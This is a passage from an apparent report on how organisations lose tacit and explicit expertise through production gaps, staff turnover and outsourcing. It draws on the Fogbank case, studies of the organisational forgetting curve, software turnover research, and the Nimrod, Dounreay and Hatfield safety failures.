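The interviews recovered 11 of the 26 steps that the surgeons had left out when unaided, but still missed 15 of the 46 steps on the full list. They probably missed more than that, because the researchers compiled the list from interviews too, so it contains only steps that at least one surgeon managed to describe. Interviewing several experts can help, since they may not all forget the same things. But a successor will still be able to learn some things only by working beside the expert, which is one reason to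 arrange an overlap period.

### Fogbank and the detail that nobody had noticed

An interview cannot recover something the expert never knew. The best-known example is Fogbank, a classified material that the United States uses in some of its nuclear warheads, including the W76. In 2000 the government started a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated. It reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, no longer knew how to make the material. Its makers had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left. Of the old production buildings, only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA built a new facility at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee, but in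 March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the nuclear part of the warhead, gave its own explanation in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The old process had left an impurity in one of the ingredients, and the finished material turned out to need it. A more modern cleaning step in the new process removed the impurity. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in their notes or to an interviewer.

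Collins calls this "unrecognised" knowledge. One person does something a certain way without realising that it matters, and a colleague picks up the habit without realising it either. If production had never stopped, Fogbank's makers might have passed on the right kind of ingredient simply by continuing to use it. A new supplier or safety rule could still have forced them to change the cleaning process, and they would have had no idea why their product had begun to fail. But they would have had recent good batches to compare with the bad ones.

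Only part of the episode's $69 million cost, often quoted as the cost of forgetting, went to relearning the process. According to GAO, NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute material as a backup. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby while it waited for the late parts.

GAO put much of the blame on management. NNSA had recognised in 2000 that Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks, and it had a sensible plan to open the new facility early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute. But the facility opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, which left only half the planned time for practice. GAO points out that this delay was almost exactly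 as long as the delay to the warhead.

The pilot plant ran out of money after 2003 because NNSA gave priority to other weapons. When work there resumed in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, but they did less of this work than planned. NNSA had given up on a substitute in 2000, partly because the navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. NNSA wrote in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that this assumption is often wrong.

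In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the recipe but admitted that retirements had made the task harder. The agency had a reputation to protect, but its statement is fairly close to GAO's, because people can have written instructions for a material and still be unable to make it.

NNSA also maintained that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The new team knew that the impurity was necessary and could control how much was present, while the original team had depended on it without knowing. For this one detail, losing the original team led to an improvement, though an expensive one.

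NukeWatch, a group that favours disarmament, notes in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads. It concludes from the recovery that the government only needed to give the problem some attention. That understates the difficulty, because "Code Blue" was a major effort and failed at first. But it is closer to GAO's findings than the popular version, in which the knowledge vanished.

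### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Before the Fogbank episode, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a long enough break in design work could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons (article reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). In their view, designers pass on their judgement by working with younger colleagues, so a break of about two generations might be enough to lose it.

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Others said that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They estimated that the country had about fifty to seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s.

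The designers' judgement was also needed after a design was finished. Parts inevitably picked up small nicks and scratches in production, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test them all. The factories therefore sent reports on individual parts to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s the designers at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

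The Soviet Union obtained a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British also tried to copy the bomb, with help from people who had worked on it at Los Alamos, and took longer than the Americans.

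These comparisons are less clear than they look. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium took a massive effort in a country devastated by war, and that part of the delay would have happened even with perfect instructions. The first test in each foreign programme also seems to have succeeded, which they concede is evidence against a strong version of their view.

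The three-year pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958 is more relevant to safety analysis. During the pause, the designers came to rely more on their computer programs, and some of the senior staff left. One person who remembered the period said that people start to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many of their weapons. The laboratories still had all their documents and programs, but their staff had lost some of the habit of doubting them.

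MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise that this testimony needs some caution, because many designers opposed a permanent ban on testing and so had a reason to stress how much depended on experience. The article also gives three reasons not to exaggerate its conclusion. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, which makes it easier to persist after a failure, as the Glasgow physicists did because they trusted the Russian result. The civilian nuclear industry and makers of conventional explosives have some of the same skills. And a group that wanted only a crude bomb might need much less expertise than the existing programmes had.

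Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, proposes an alternative, transactional view, in which tacit knowledge belongs to the dealings between people and is not a fixed stock that individuals carry until they retire. What needs explaining then depends on who is asking and what they already know. The sapphire case fits this view quite well, since Chekhov could not have listed in advance what the Glasgow group lacked, and found it out by working with them. On this view, a technology can survive the loss of its experts, because a capable new group can rebuild the knowledge in its own way. But a safety analysis may be in use while the new group is still rebuilding that knowledge.

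Fogbank supports part of each position. The engineers failed to repeat the old process until they did new research, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted. MacKenzie and Spinardi also saw no reason to expect re-creating lost tacit knowledge to be any easier than creating it, but the engineers ended up with more explicit knowledge than the original workers had. The case does not fully test their argument, because production had stopped for only about fifteen years and the pilot plant had survived.

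More recent writing gives tacit knowledge a smaller role. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats its erosion as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of materials and institutions. That seems more plausible than relying on forgetting alone. How quickly people forget in more ordinary workplaces is a question for studies of staff turnover.

### How Los Alamos preserves knowledge now

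The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so few of today's designers can have learned from one. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a classified archive of millions of documents going back to the 1940s, but it says it relies on mentoring and the "deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge" for lessons that manuals and databases do not contain. It devoted the spring 2026 issue of its magazine to the subject.

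The laboratory has built an AI chatbot called Terrier to make the archive easier to use. Researchers type in a question, and Terrier finds documents that address it. It now covers more than two million documents, including some from Rocky Flats. Its developers calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index everything by hand.

Terrier depends on a map of how concepts in weapons work are related. The team first built this map by interviewing experts, which was slow. It now uses large language models to summarise archived documents and pick out keywords, and experts can review the results. This is much faster, but the models can find only what is in the archive, so they miss anything unwritten that an expert might have mentioned in an interview.

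Terrier should therefore be most useful for a milder form of neglect, where the answer was written down but can no longer be found. If it had existed in 2000, it might have found any surviving specifications for Fogbank's ingredients. It could not have found a record that the impurity was important, because nobody had known that it was.

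## How much is lost when people leave or teams are redrawn?

Since 1990, economists have measured how fast organisations forget, mostly from the labour that went into building ships and aircraft. Other researchers have studied software defects after engineers leave, and how well surgeons and stock analysts perform in unfamiliar organisations. Nobody seems to have measured the loss for safety analyses, perhaps because mistakes in them are rare and can stay hidden for years, so any estimate has to rely on analogy. Two of the closest cases, an engineering design firm and the ambulance crews of Mississippi, gave opposite results.

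### How the forgetting model works

Research on forgetting grew out of research on learning. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, traces it to Wright, who noticed before the Second World War that the labour needed to build an airframe fell by a constant percentage, which he put at about 20%, whenever the total number built doubled.

On Wright's curve, an aircraft finished ten years ago counts for as much experience as one finished last week. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let old experience count for less. The standard model is:

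K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

The terms are:

- K(t), the organisation's stock of useful experience at the end of month t, counted in units built;
- q(t), the number of units it built during that month;
- λ, the share of the previous month's stock that it retains, where 1 means that it forgets nothing.

If production stops (q = 0), the organisation keeps a fraction λ of its experience each month, so λⁿ remains after n months. With a λ of 0.96, about 61% remains after a year, and half is gone in 17 months. With a λ of 0.75, about 3% remains after a year, and half is gone in under two and a half months.

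In this model an organisation also forgets while it is working. At a steady monthly output q, its stock of experience levels off at q/(1−λ), where each month's new experience just replaces what fades. That is 25 months' output if λ is 0.96 and four months' output if it is 0.75. Even at the slower rate of forgetting, a team that carries out a safety analysis once a year would have the equivalent of no more than about 2.6 analyses to draw on just after finishing one, however many years it had been doing them.

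Performance falls less steeply than experience. On Wright's curve, the hours needed for each unit are proportional to experience, K, raised to the power −0.32. An organisation that kept 61% of its experience would therefore need about 17% more hours per unit than before, and one that kept 3% would need about three times as many as before.

The model treats all experience alike, so it doesn't distinguish tacit expertise from explicit knowledge. It also sets no lower limit on how much experience remains. Over a gap of fifteen years, as with Fogbank, even a λ of 0.96 leaves less than a thousandth of the original stock, which cannot be right for an organisation that still has a pilot plant and some documents. The estimates are probably more useful for the first year or two after a change than for long gaps.

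### How fast do organisations forget?

The best-known estimates come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that the United States built during the Second World War. According to Bongers, 16 yards built 2,580 of them to the same design, which made the work close to a repeated experiment. An early analysis by Searle found that the labour needed for each ship fell by 55% in three years.

Using data from 13 of the shipyards, Argote and colleagues estimated that only 3.2% of the knowledge a yard had at the start of a year would remain at the end, which means keeping about 75% from each month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75). They concluded that the number of ships a yard has built greatly overstates how much knowledge it retains.

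Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives, which were detailed enough to adjust for changes in the mix of ships a yard was building. The rates of forgetting that Thompson estimated were much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, cites a writer named Hidalgo, who puts Thompson's estimate of knowledge loss at 3–6% a month and infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. Only the upper end of the range supports that inference, because a yard would have 48% of its knowledge left after a year at 6% a month, but 69% at 3%. The 3–6% figure is also third-hand and hard to reconcile with Thompson's own statement that the rate may be zero.

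In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose production rate rose and fell sharply. Benkard estimated that the company retained about 61% of its experience after a year, or 96% after a month. This differs greatly from the first estimate for the Liberty ships, although both products took large workforces a long time to assemble.

Design work is closer to safety analysis than riveting is. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* draws on seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and reports "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". The firm even learned faster as it gained experience. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single firm that had not handed its work to new people and presumably kept working on similar projects throughout.

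Ambulance crews, like safety analysts, can kill people by making mistakes. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) found that ambulance companies in Mississippi kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next. At that rate, about 25% remains after a year.

| Study | Work | Experience left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships, 13 yards | About 3% |
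| David and Brachet | Ambulance runs in Mississippi | About 24% |
| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 airliners | About 61% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships, from archive records | Much more than 3%, possibly all |
| *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | Projects at an architectural engineering firm | Virtually all |

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Researchers can't observe forgetting directly in these data, so they infer λ from periods when workers were slower than their past output would predict. The estimate can therefore include slowdowns that had other causes.

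In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) added figures on equipment investment and ship quality to the older data on the Liberty shipyards. Some of the apparent learning came from new equipment, and part of the rest came from building worse ships. In the older data, a yard that sped up by taking less care and slowed down when it took more would appear to have learned and then forgotten.

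The aircraft evidence has a similar problem. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes the work of Nickelsburg and Pilarski, economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They could see what happened on the assembly line when production slowed, and they asked whether workers forgot or some other disruption raised costs. According to Bongers, they and a colleague, Kleiner, found that costs rose when the company built two models, the DC-9 and the MD-80, on the same line. Bongers's results for fighter aircraft fit this. The F-35A shares its airframe and assembly line with two other versions, and each doubling of output cut its cost by around 9%, compared with around 14% for two other recent fighters.

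Some of the variation is probably real, because people forget some kinds of work faster than others. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* describes an experiment in which paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning two tasks and came back up to 114 days later. The 31 people who produced usable data forgot a good deal of the procedural task, which had a sequence of steps to remember. The results suggested that forgetting may be negligible for continuous-control tasks, such as riding a bicycle. How much people forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away.

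Running a damage model is a procedural task, so an analyst who has not done it for a year may well be rusty. Judging whether to believe the result is neither procedural nor much like a physical skill such as riding a bicycle, and the experiment is of little help in estimating how long that judgment lasts.

David and Brachet also cite earlier research in which people lost speed sooner than accuracy. Most studies of organisational forgetting measure speed or cost, so they may exaggerate the loss for work in which accuracy matters more. However, *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers of one car maker, and reports that forgetting also affected gains in quality.

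### Is it the people who leave or the people who stay?

The shipyard and aircraft data record what each organisation produced but not who was working there, so they cannot separate the skill lost when staff get out of practice from the experience lost when staff leave. A company should give its staff more practice to address the first loss and try to keep them to address the second.

David and Brachet could separate the two because Mississippi recorded which paramedic went on each ambulance run. They built a history of each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance from 2001 to 2005 by the time between the alert and the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. They adjusted for the patient's injuries, the type of accident, the location and the time of day.

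Each quarter, a company retained 77% of the value of past experience among paramedics who stayed, but only 37% among those who left. At those rates, after a year it would retain about 35% of the value of a stayer's old experience and about 2% of a leaver's. David and Brachet calculate that turnover accounted for 62% of all forgetting when a novice replaced an average paramedic. The other 38% came from paramedics who were still employed, so keeping the whole team would not have prevented that part of the loss.

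The loss of experience had only a modest effect on performance. A paramedic with 50% more experience was about 40 seconds faster, and each extra day since the last injury call added about one second. By these estimates, a paramedic who lost three-quarters of their experience would take about two minutes longer on a 36-minute run. David and Brachet could not tell whether the extra time affected survival, because Mississippi did not systematically collect data on what happened to patients in hospital.

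The study also gives a reason to distrust staff turnover rates, the figures a manager is most likely to have. Two companies of the same size that each lose one paramedic have the same turnover rate, even if one lost a veteran and the other a beginner. Companies with high turnover at first appeared much slower, but most of the difference disappeared when David and Brachet compared each area only with itself over time. They suggest this is because small companies, which tend to have higher turnover rates, are common in the countryside, where ambulances have further to drive. Turnover rates were also almost useless for measuring how much experience a company had lost. Before a reassignment, it would be more useful to ask how many times the people leaving have done the analysis, and how many times the people staying have.

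In David and Brachet's study, dispatchers sent whichever ambulance was nearest and free, so experienced crews did not systematically get easier or harder calls. Most workplace data lack this advantage. If a manager gives the most difficult safety analyses to the best analysts, for example, comparing their performance with that of others is much harder. David and Brachet also checked whether paramedics who dropped out of the data distorted their estimates of individual skill, and found no evidence of it.

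### What happens to software after its engineers leave?

Software development is somewhat more like safety analysis than ambulance work is, because it also produces written work that other people must understand and maintain.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested whether Microsoft's organisation could predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail after release. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code, compiled into about 3,400 files. For each file, they calculated eight organisational measures, including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those engineers had since left the company, and how high in the hierarchy the first manager was whose staff had made most of the changes to the file.

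A statistical model using the eight measures of who had worked on the program identified 84% of the failure-prone files, and 86% of the files it flagged were failure-prone. A model using the complexity of the code identified 66% of the failure-prone files, and 79% of the files it flagged were failure-prone.

The model used all eight measures together, so the result does not show how much harm the departures did. A file that many engineers have left is usually one that many worked on, and it may also be old, large or unpleasant to maintain. The measure is still useful as a warning, because a manager deciding where to send reviewers does not need to know what caused the faults.

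In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects*, Mockus (2010) examined which code changes in a large software project led to defects that customers later reported. Changes made close to an organisational change or after recent departures were more likely to cause them. Spreading the work over several sites was also associated with lower quality, although some earlier studies had found no such effect. The study is probably the closest there is to a measurement of how reassignment affects technical work, but the project may have reorganised because it was already in trouble, and people also tend to leave projects that are going badly.

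Foucault, Palyart, Blanc and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, studied five projects and found lower quality where newcomers from outside the project had been more active. If that holds elsewhere, the receiving team's inexperience may matter as much as the old team's departure. Rigby, Zhu, Donadelli and Mockus (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, counted the files that no longer had an active author after people left Google's Chrome browser project and a project at the telecoms company Avaya. They found that occasional losses were several times larger than the average, so an average turnover rate gives little warning of them.

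A software project can lose all its main developers and still recover. Avelino et al. (2019), in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 16% of them, all the developers the project most depended on had left at some point, and 41% of those projects survived because others took over. Survival here means that somebody resumed the work, which doesn't show that the new developers understood it as well as the old ones. Open-source projects also have an advantage over most safety analyses, because thousands of users may already have been reading the code and reporting its faults.

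### Does skill travel with the person?

Several studies suggest that some expertise stays behind when people leave, so an organisation may not be able to preserve all of it by moving or hiring the right people.

Even a small change in the work can limit the value of experience. David and Brachet tested whether paramedics became faster at injury calls by attending medical emergencies such as strokes and heart attacks, and found no clear benefit. Yet the paramedics had the same ambulance and partner for both kinds of call, and some of the treatment was presumably similar. An engineer with ten years' experience of one damage model may likewise be less prepared for another than you would expect from their CV.

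Some surgeons operate at more than one hospital during the same period, which makes them a good test of whether the workplace matters. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) compared death rates for heart bypass operations in Pennsylvania, allowing for how ill the patients were. When surgeons had recently done more operations at a particular hospital, their patients there were less likely to die. Extra operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. The surgeons had the same manual ability and training wherever they worked, so part of their performance must have depended on knowing the local staff, equipment and routines. The paper offers some preliminary evidence for this explanation.

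The finding casts some doubt on plans to hire an outside expert to take over an analysis. But it concerns an operation in which a team has to coordinate within seconds, and an analyst usually has time to ask where things are.

Stock analysts, who research companies and recommend which shares to buy, do work that looks more like a safety analyst's. *Can They Take It with Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed analysts whom professional investors had voted the best in their field. Those who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for analysts who moved to firms with weaker resources and for those who moved alone, while those who moved to firms with better resources had no decline.

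The investors' votes partly measure reputation, which can suffer when an analyst joins a less famous bank even if the analysis is just as good. Analysts also choose when to move and whether to take colleagues with them, and those who can bring a whole team may already be better at their jobs. Still, the advantage of moving with colleagues is what one would expect if team members know whom to ask and whose doubts to take seriously. This evidence suggests that Boeing's original plan to move its Huntington Beach engineers to Texas as a group was better than it looked after most of them refused, and that persuading a handful of the best to go would not have been a full substitute.

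## What changes when the analysis goes to a contractor?

When an organisation pays a contractor to do its safety analysis, its own staff get out of practice. Later, usually after some years, it also loses the ability to judge the contractor's work. At first, most of the people who read the contractor's reports used to write such reports themselves, and they remember where the weak points tend to be. As they retire or move on, people who have only ever managed the contract replace them.

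Managers generally accept that their own staff will lose practice at the analysis, since they hired the contractor to do it. The loss of judgement is easier to miss, because reports still arrive and the people most likely to notice a bad one have left. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at the University of York. Kelly argues that it takes one person to develop a safety case and another to criticise its assumptions, and that the critic's skills are too often missing.

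Charles Haddon-Cave, an English judge, saw this when he investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. A contractor had written most of the aircraft's safety case.

### How a contract narrows the analysis

A contract specifies what the contractor must examine, the deadline, and what it must deliver to get paid. An in-house engineer who notices something odd outside her assignment can often spend an afternoon on it, but a contractor's engineer may first have to find someone to pay for the time. The shuttle's debris team had a related problem in 2003, when contractual arrangements discouraged it from consulting the engineers in California.

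Haddon-Cave found that British military safety cases often had a narrow scope. Consultants wrote them in back offices, with little practical knowledge of the aircraft and sometimes perhaps without ever having seen one. The safety cases described old aircraft as designed and left out decades of wear, which the consultants could hardly have learned about without talking to the people who did the repairs.

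A contractor who is paid on delivery has an incentive to produce a finished document. An unresolved hazard may be the most useful thing an analyst can report, but under such a contract it looks like work the contractor failed to finish. Haddon-Cave thought that many safety cases were long partly to justify the invoice, and that they tended to conclude, as the customer wanted, that the equipment was safe.

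This was one judge's assessment, and he did not compare contractors' safety cases with in-house ones, which can also be long and written to please. But Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints earlier. A senior railway inspector told it that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and executives said they had been surprised by how much their own employees could contribute.

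### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and then exploded. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, run into a closed bay next to a fuel tank, and ignited on the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

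The danger had built up over twenty years. The aircraft's makers fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) treats all three as design flaws that played a crucial part in the accident.

The safety case was the best chance to find them. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft, including those that had been flying for decades. The customer was the Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team that looked after the Nimrod fleet. BAE Systems, successor to the companies that had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod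 MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, cost £400,000.

Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems rushed its part and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It had not properly assessed hazard H73, a fire started by the cross-feed duct, which was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

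At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. This is roughly what one would expect when a customer pays for a completed product. However, the Review's summary blames poor management and raises questions about BAE's ethics, and does not mention the terms of payment.

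The MOD team should have noticed, but it had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision, and it did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off. It then classed H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said the risk of an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable". He thought it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

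QinetiQ was supposed to provide a second check on BAE's work, but it sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical handover meeting and then approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave recalled in 2017 that QinetiQ signed off during a PowerPoint session.

The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew from daily work how the aircraft leaked and how people actually flew and repaired it. None of them helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

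Haddon-Cave concluded that the MOD team had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage and had "outsourced its thinking". An intelligent customer can specify the work, understand the result and challenge the contractor. To do so, the team would have had to make BAE talk to the people at Kinloss, read what BAE produced, and ask why so many hazards were still open and what exactly the further work was.

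### How far was contracting out to blame?

Some of these failures had little to do with tacit expertise. Anyone who opened BAE's reports could have counted the open hazards. But classifying H73 took judgement, because someone had to decide how likely fuel was to reach a hot pipe in an aircraft more than thirty years old. The MOD team itself misclassified the hazard, after the contractor had finished.

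Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, but an in-house team might not have written one either. The RAF had known about fuel leaks since the 1970s and had come to see them as normal. The people who worked on the safety case generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the crews at Kinloss might have assumed the same.

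BAE also had more reason than any other contractor to know the aircraft, since its predecessors had designed it, but it still missed their mistakes. The knowledge may have left the company with the original designers, or the staff may have been reluctant to look for faults in their own firm's design. Either would be a reason for the customer to check the analysis more carefully.

According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". This was fair as to the fuel's source, since Haddon-Cave could identify only the most likely of several, but he had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the Review came out, accepted full responsibility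 for "a number of failings" in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised unreservedly. It did not mention the finding that the company had deliberately hidden the number of open hazards from its customer. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but stop outsourcing them. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write shorter ones, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

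### The cuts at the Ministry of Defence

BAE compiled the safety case retrospectively, so it did not take over an earlier team's work as in a usual handover. But in the preceding years the MOD had lost much of the engineering supervision that might have caught a bad safety case.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, traces this to a government defence review in 1998. The organisation that supported aircraft in service had to reduce its costs by 20% in about five years. In 2002 the MOD also began a programme to cut staff by 20% to 40%. Contractors took over more of the work that uniformed staff had done. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, and its full airworthiness audits and flight safety inspectorate also disappeared.

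In July 1998, a review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and that their experience was declining. It called for "highly attentive management". In the notes of a meeting two months later, the warning was dismissed as uninformed "crew-room level" comment. When Haddon-Cave visited Kinloss ten years later, ordinary staff told him many of the same things.

Baber had to deliver savings, support aircraft in two wars and keep the Nimrods flying past their planned retirement because their replacement was late. He told Haddon-Cave he had felt "abandoned" when a reorganisation removed the level of senior officers above him who had shared responsibility for airworthiness. A former senior RAF officer recalled that ambitious officers once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to master the budget instead.

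Haddon-Cave thought the cuts partly explained the failures of Baber and his colleagues but did not excuse them. The argument is plausible, although the inquiry worked backwards from a crash, which makes it easy to see every earlier cut as a cause. Haddon-Cave did find similar faults in a significant proportion of the MOD's other safety cases, so the problem was not limited to one careless team. The pressure also had the same source as the outsourcing, and an organisation that contracts out analysis to save money is likely to be cutting the staff who would check it.

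### Dounreay

At Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, inspectors found that the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) had been weakened as a customer of its contractors, although there had been no fatal accident. UKAEA had begun work there in the 1950s, and by 1998 it was dismantling three reactors, a job that could take up to a century. Such work depends on people who remember how colleagues altered the plant and what they left inside it.

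In June 1998, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive and Scotland's environmental regulator audited the Dounreay site. Their main finding, Business Insurance (1998) reported, was that organisational changes over the previous four years had weakened the site's management and technical resources. Experienced staff had left, contractors had replaced employees, and responsibilities for health and safety had become unclear. The site depended too much on its contractors. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* adds that senior managers did not regularly walk around the plant.

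*Hazard alert at Dounreay in new safety scare* (Arthur, 1998) mentions an earlier inspector's report that described an "us and them" attitude between contractors and management. Such an attitude can keep tacit expertise from being passed on, because people seldom share their doubts with someone they regard as an outsider.

The audit's terms of reference included "the effects of contractorisation" (Hansard, 1998), so the inspectors were looking for such effects from the start. They also could not easily have separated the effects of using contractors from those of losing experienced staff, since both changes happened over the same four years. UKAEA accepted that it needed a change of culture but pointed out that the inspectors had judged the site "presently safe" (Nuclear Engineering International).

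The problems at Dounreay took longer to fix than to develop. The Health and Safety Executive's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* lists 143 recommendations, of which UKAEA had fully dealt with 89 by 2001. Inspectors continued to follow up the other 54 in a report that runs to April 2008. Not all of these will have concerned staffing, and old buildings and waste are slow to deal with. But Dounreay's technical base had run down in about four years, even though it was a licensed nuclear site under regular inspection.

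### Hatfield and the cracked rail

On 17 October 2000 an express train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 115 miles per hour, killing four people and injuring 70. A rail had broken into more than 300 pieces. The track belonged to Railtrack, the private company that took it over when the government broke up the state railway in the 1990s. A contractor, Balfour Beatty, maintained that section.

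The official final report attributes the broken rail to "multiple and preexisting fatigue cracks" (quoted in North Mymms History Project, 2023). According to Engineering X, a safety programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering, the underlying causes were that Balfour Beatty had not managed the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and that Railtrack had not managed Balfour Beatty effectively.

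Railtrack may never have known much about the type of cracking that caused the Hatfield accident, although people often cite Hatfield as the case of a company that contracted out its engineering and forgot how rails fail. The cracks came from rolling contact fatigue, in which the repeated load of passing wheels makes small cracks grow until the rail breaks. Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?* says that before the accident few people had heard of "gauge corner cracking", the form it took at Hatfield. According to BreakingNews.ie, the Health and Safety Executive found that Railtrack's ultrasonic inspection methods did not seem to have been specifically developed to detect such cracks.

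Yet there were warnings about this particular rail. Someone had inspected it by eye in the week before the derailment, and there was already a plan to replace it. *Remembering Hatfield*, by Britain's rail safety body RSSB, notes that the replacement was due months after the accident, and that the industry as a whole had failed to act on the information it was getting about fatigue at the site. People knew the rail was in poor condition but misjudged how urgent the problem was. A customer needs to be able to judge urgency when a contractor reports a defect, and Railtrack had too little of that ability, whether it had lost it or never acquired it.

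Railtrack's response suggests the same. It inspected the rest of the network, found much more of the same cracking, and imposed widespread speed restrictions, presumably because it could not quickly tell the dangerous cracks from the harmless ones. The disruption led to the company's later collapse.

### When is a contractor the better choice?

A contractor may employ the people who understand the system. The experienced Crater analysts in California worked for Boeing, not NASA, and taking the analysis from them to do it in house would have made it worse. This advantage lasts only while the same people do the work. The customer's contract is with the company, which can move, replace or dismiss its experts, as Boeing's relocation showed.

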